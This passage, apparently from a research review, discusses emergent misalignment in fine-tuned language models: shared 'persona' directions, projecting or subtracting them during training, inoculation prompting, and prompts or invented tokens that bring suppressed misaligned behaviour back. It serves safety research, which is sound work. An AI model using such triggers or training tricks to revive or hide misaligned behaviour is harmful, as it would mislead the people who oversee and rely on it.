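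Drake and Eberstadt found much less sharing. They first rescaled the activations to give less weight to directions in which all texts vary a lot. The persona directions from insecure code and bad medical advice then had a similarity of only 0.27, and the other five pairs among the four datasets had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Rescaling lowered the similarity between finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Projecting the insecure-code direction out of the medically trained model also did not reduce its misalignment.

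*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a more worrying result in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. After the model was trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing the misalignment direction found in a version trained on insecure code made it more misaligned.

These findings may be compatible with Nadaf's. The three published models with a shared shift had all learned from bad advice in prose, while the failures to transfer are between prose and code. Nadaf also removed four dimensions at each layer, which would allow for more differences between datasets than removing a single direction. Still, it seems risky to assume that removing a direction found with one kind of bad data will protect against another kind.

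### Projecting out and pushing away

The most surprising result in Drake and Eberstadt's paper is that subtracting the persona direction during training increased misalignment. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from its activations. Averaged over three training runs, this raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length gave 15–19%, so the rise was specific to the persona direction.

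Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Subtraction is the reverse of preventative steering, in which Tang and colleagues added the unwanted direction during training. To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, let u be the persona reading that the model's own weights produce. Suppose u starts at 1, and the later layers need a reading of 5 to fit the bad training data.

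| During training | What later layers see | Where training moves u | Reading once the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | u | 5 | 5 |
| Add 4 | u + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 4 | u − 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Project out | 0 | Nowhere | 1 |

Subtracting 4 during training still lets the weights adjust the reading, but they must produce 9 instead of 5 to fit the data. When the subtraction stops, the model has more of the persona than ordinary training would have given it. Projecting out the direction fixes the reading at 0 whatever the weights are. Changing u then has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't change it.

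In practice, a model may fit the data through other directions, as it apparently did in BLOCK-EM, and then projecting one direction out won't prevent the trait. A large subtraction may also push activations to values that never occurred in training. Drake and Eberstadt infer the compensation from the rise in misaligned answers. Measuring an overshoot in the persona reading itself would be more convincing.

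They also warn that removing the direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful, but their experiment shows this only for subtraction. Nadaf projected a persona subspace out during training on openly harmful advice, and misalignment disappeared. Nadaf argues that the results differ because one experiment used subtraction and the other used projection. This fits the arithmetic above, but the experiments also differ in model size and in whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Neither paper compares the two operations during training on the same model and data.

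The arithmetic also casts doubt on another of their conclusions. When they added the persona direction during full fine-tuning on code, the model did not become misaligned, and they take this as evidence that broad misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. But preventative steering also adds a direction during training, which should leave the weights with less to learn. We would therefore expect no misalignment even if the trait did lie along a single direction.

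### Changing the prompt instead

Inoculation prompting is meant to make the persona unnecessary without editing the activations. Drake and Eberstadt put a prompt before each insecure-code example that presented it as a legitimate security exercise the user had asked for. This gives an innocent explanation for the insecure code, so training on it is less likely to make the model adopt a malicious persona. With LoRA training, the rate of misaligned answers when the models were tested without the prompt fell from 4.75% to zero in the chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Drift along the persona direction also fell close to zero.

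Insecure code also fell, from 28% to 10% of the chat model's coherent code. If the goal was to teach the model to write insecure code, the prompt made the training less effective, though the model may still do so when the prompt is present.

Nadaf found that a similar framing weakened the push towards misaligned answers at the first training step. Scrambling the text left about a tenth of the effect, so most of the effect comes from the framing's meaning. Nadaf didn't train a model all the way through with this framing.

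Some prompts can also bring a trait back after inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. Similarity in activations predicted how strongly the behaviour returned better than similarity in wording.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark a "quarantine" setting during training. Every tested prompt that contained the token made the model more misaligned. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the token with an ordinary English synonym, often had the same effect, though its strength varied widely between training runs. A user could therefore trigger the trait by accident with a prompt meant to rule it out.
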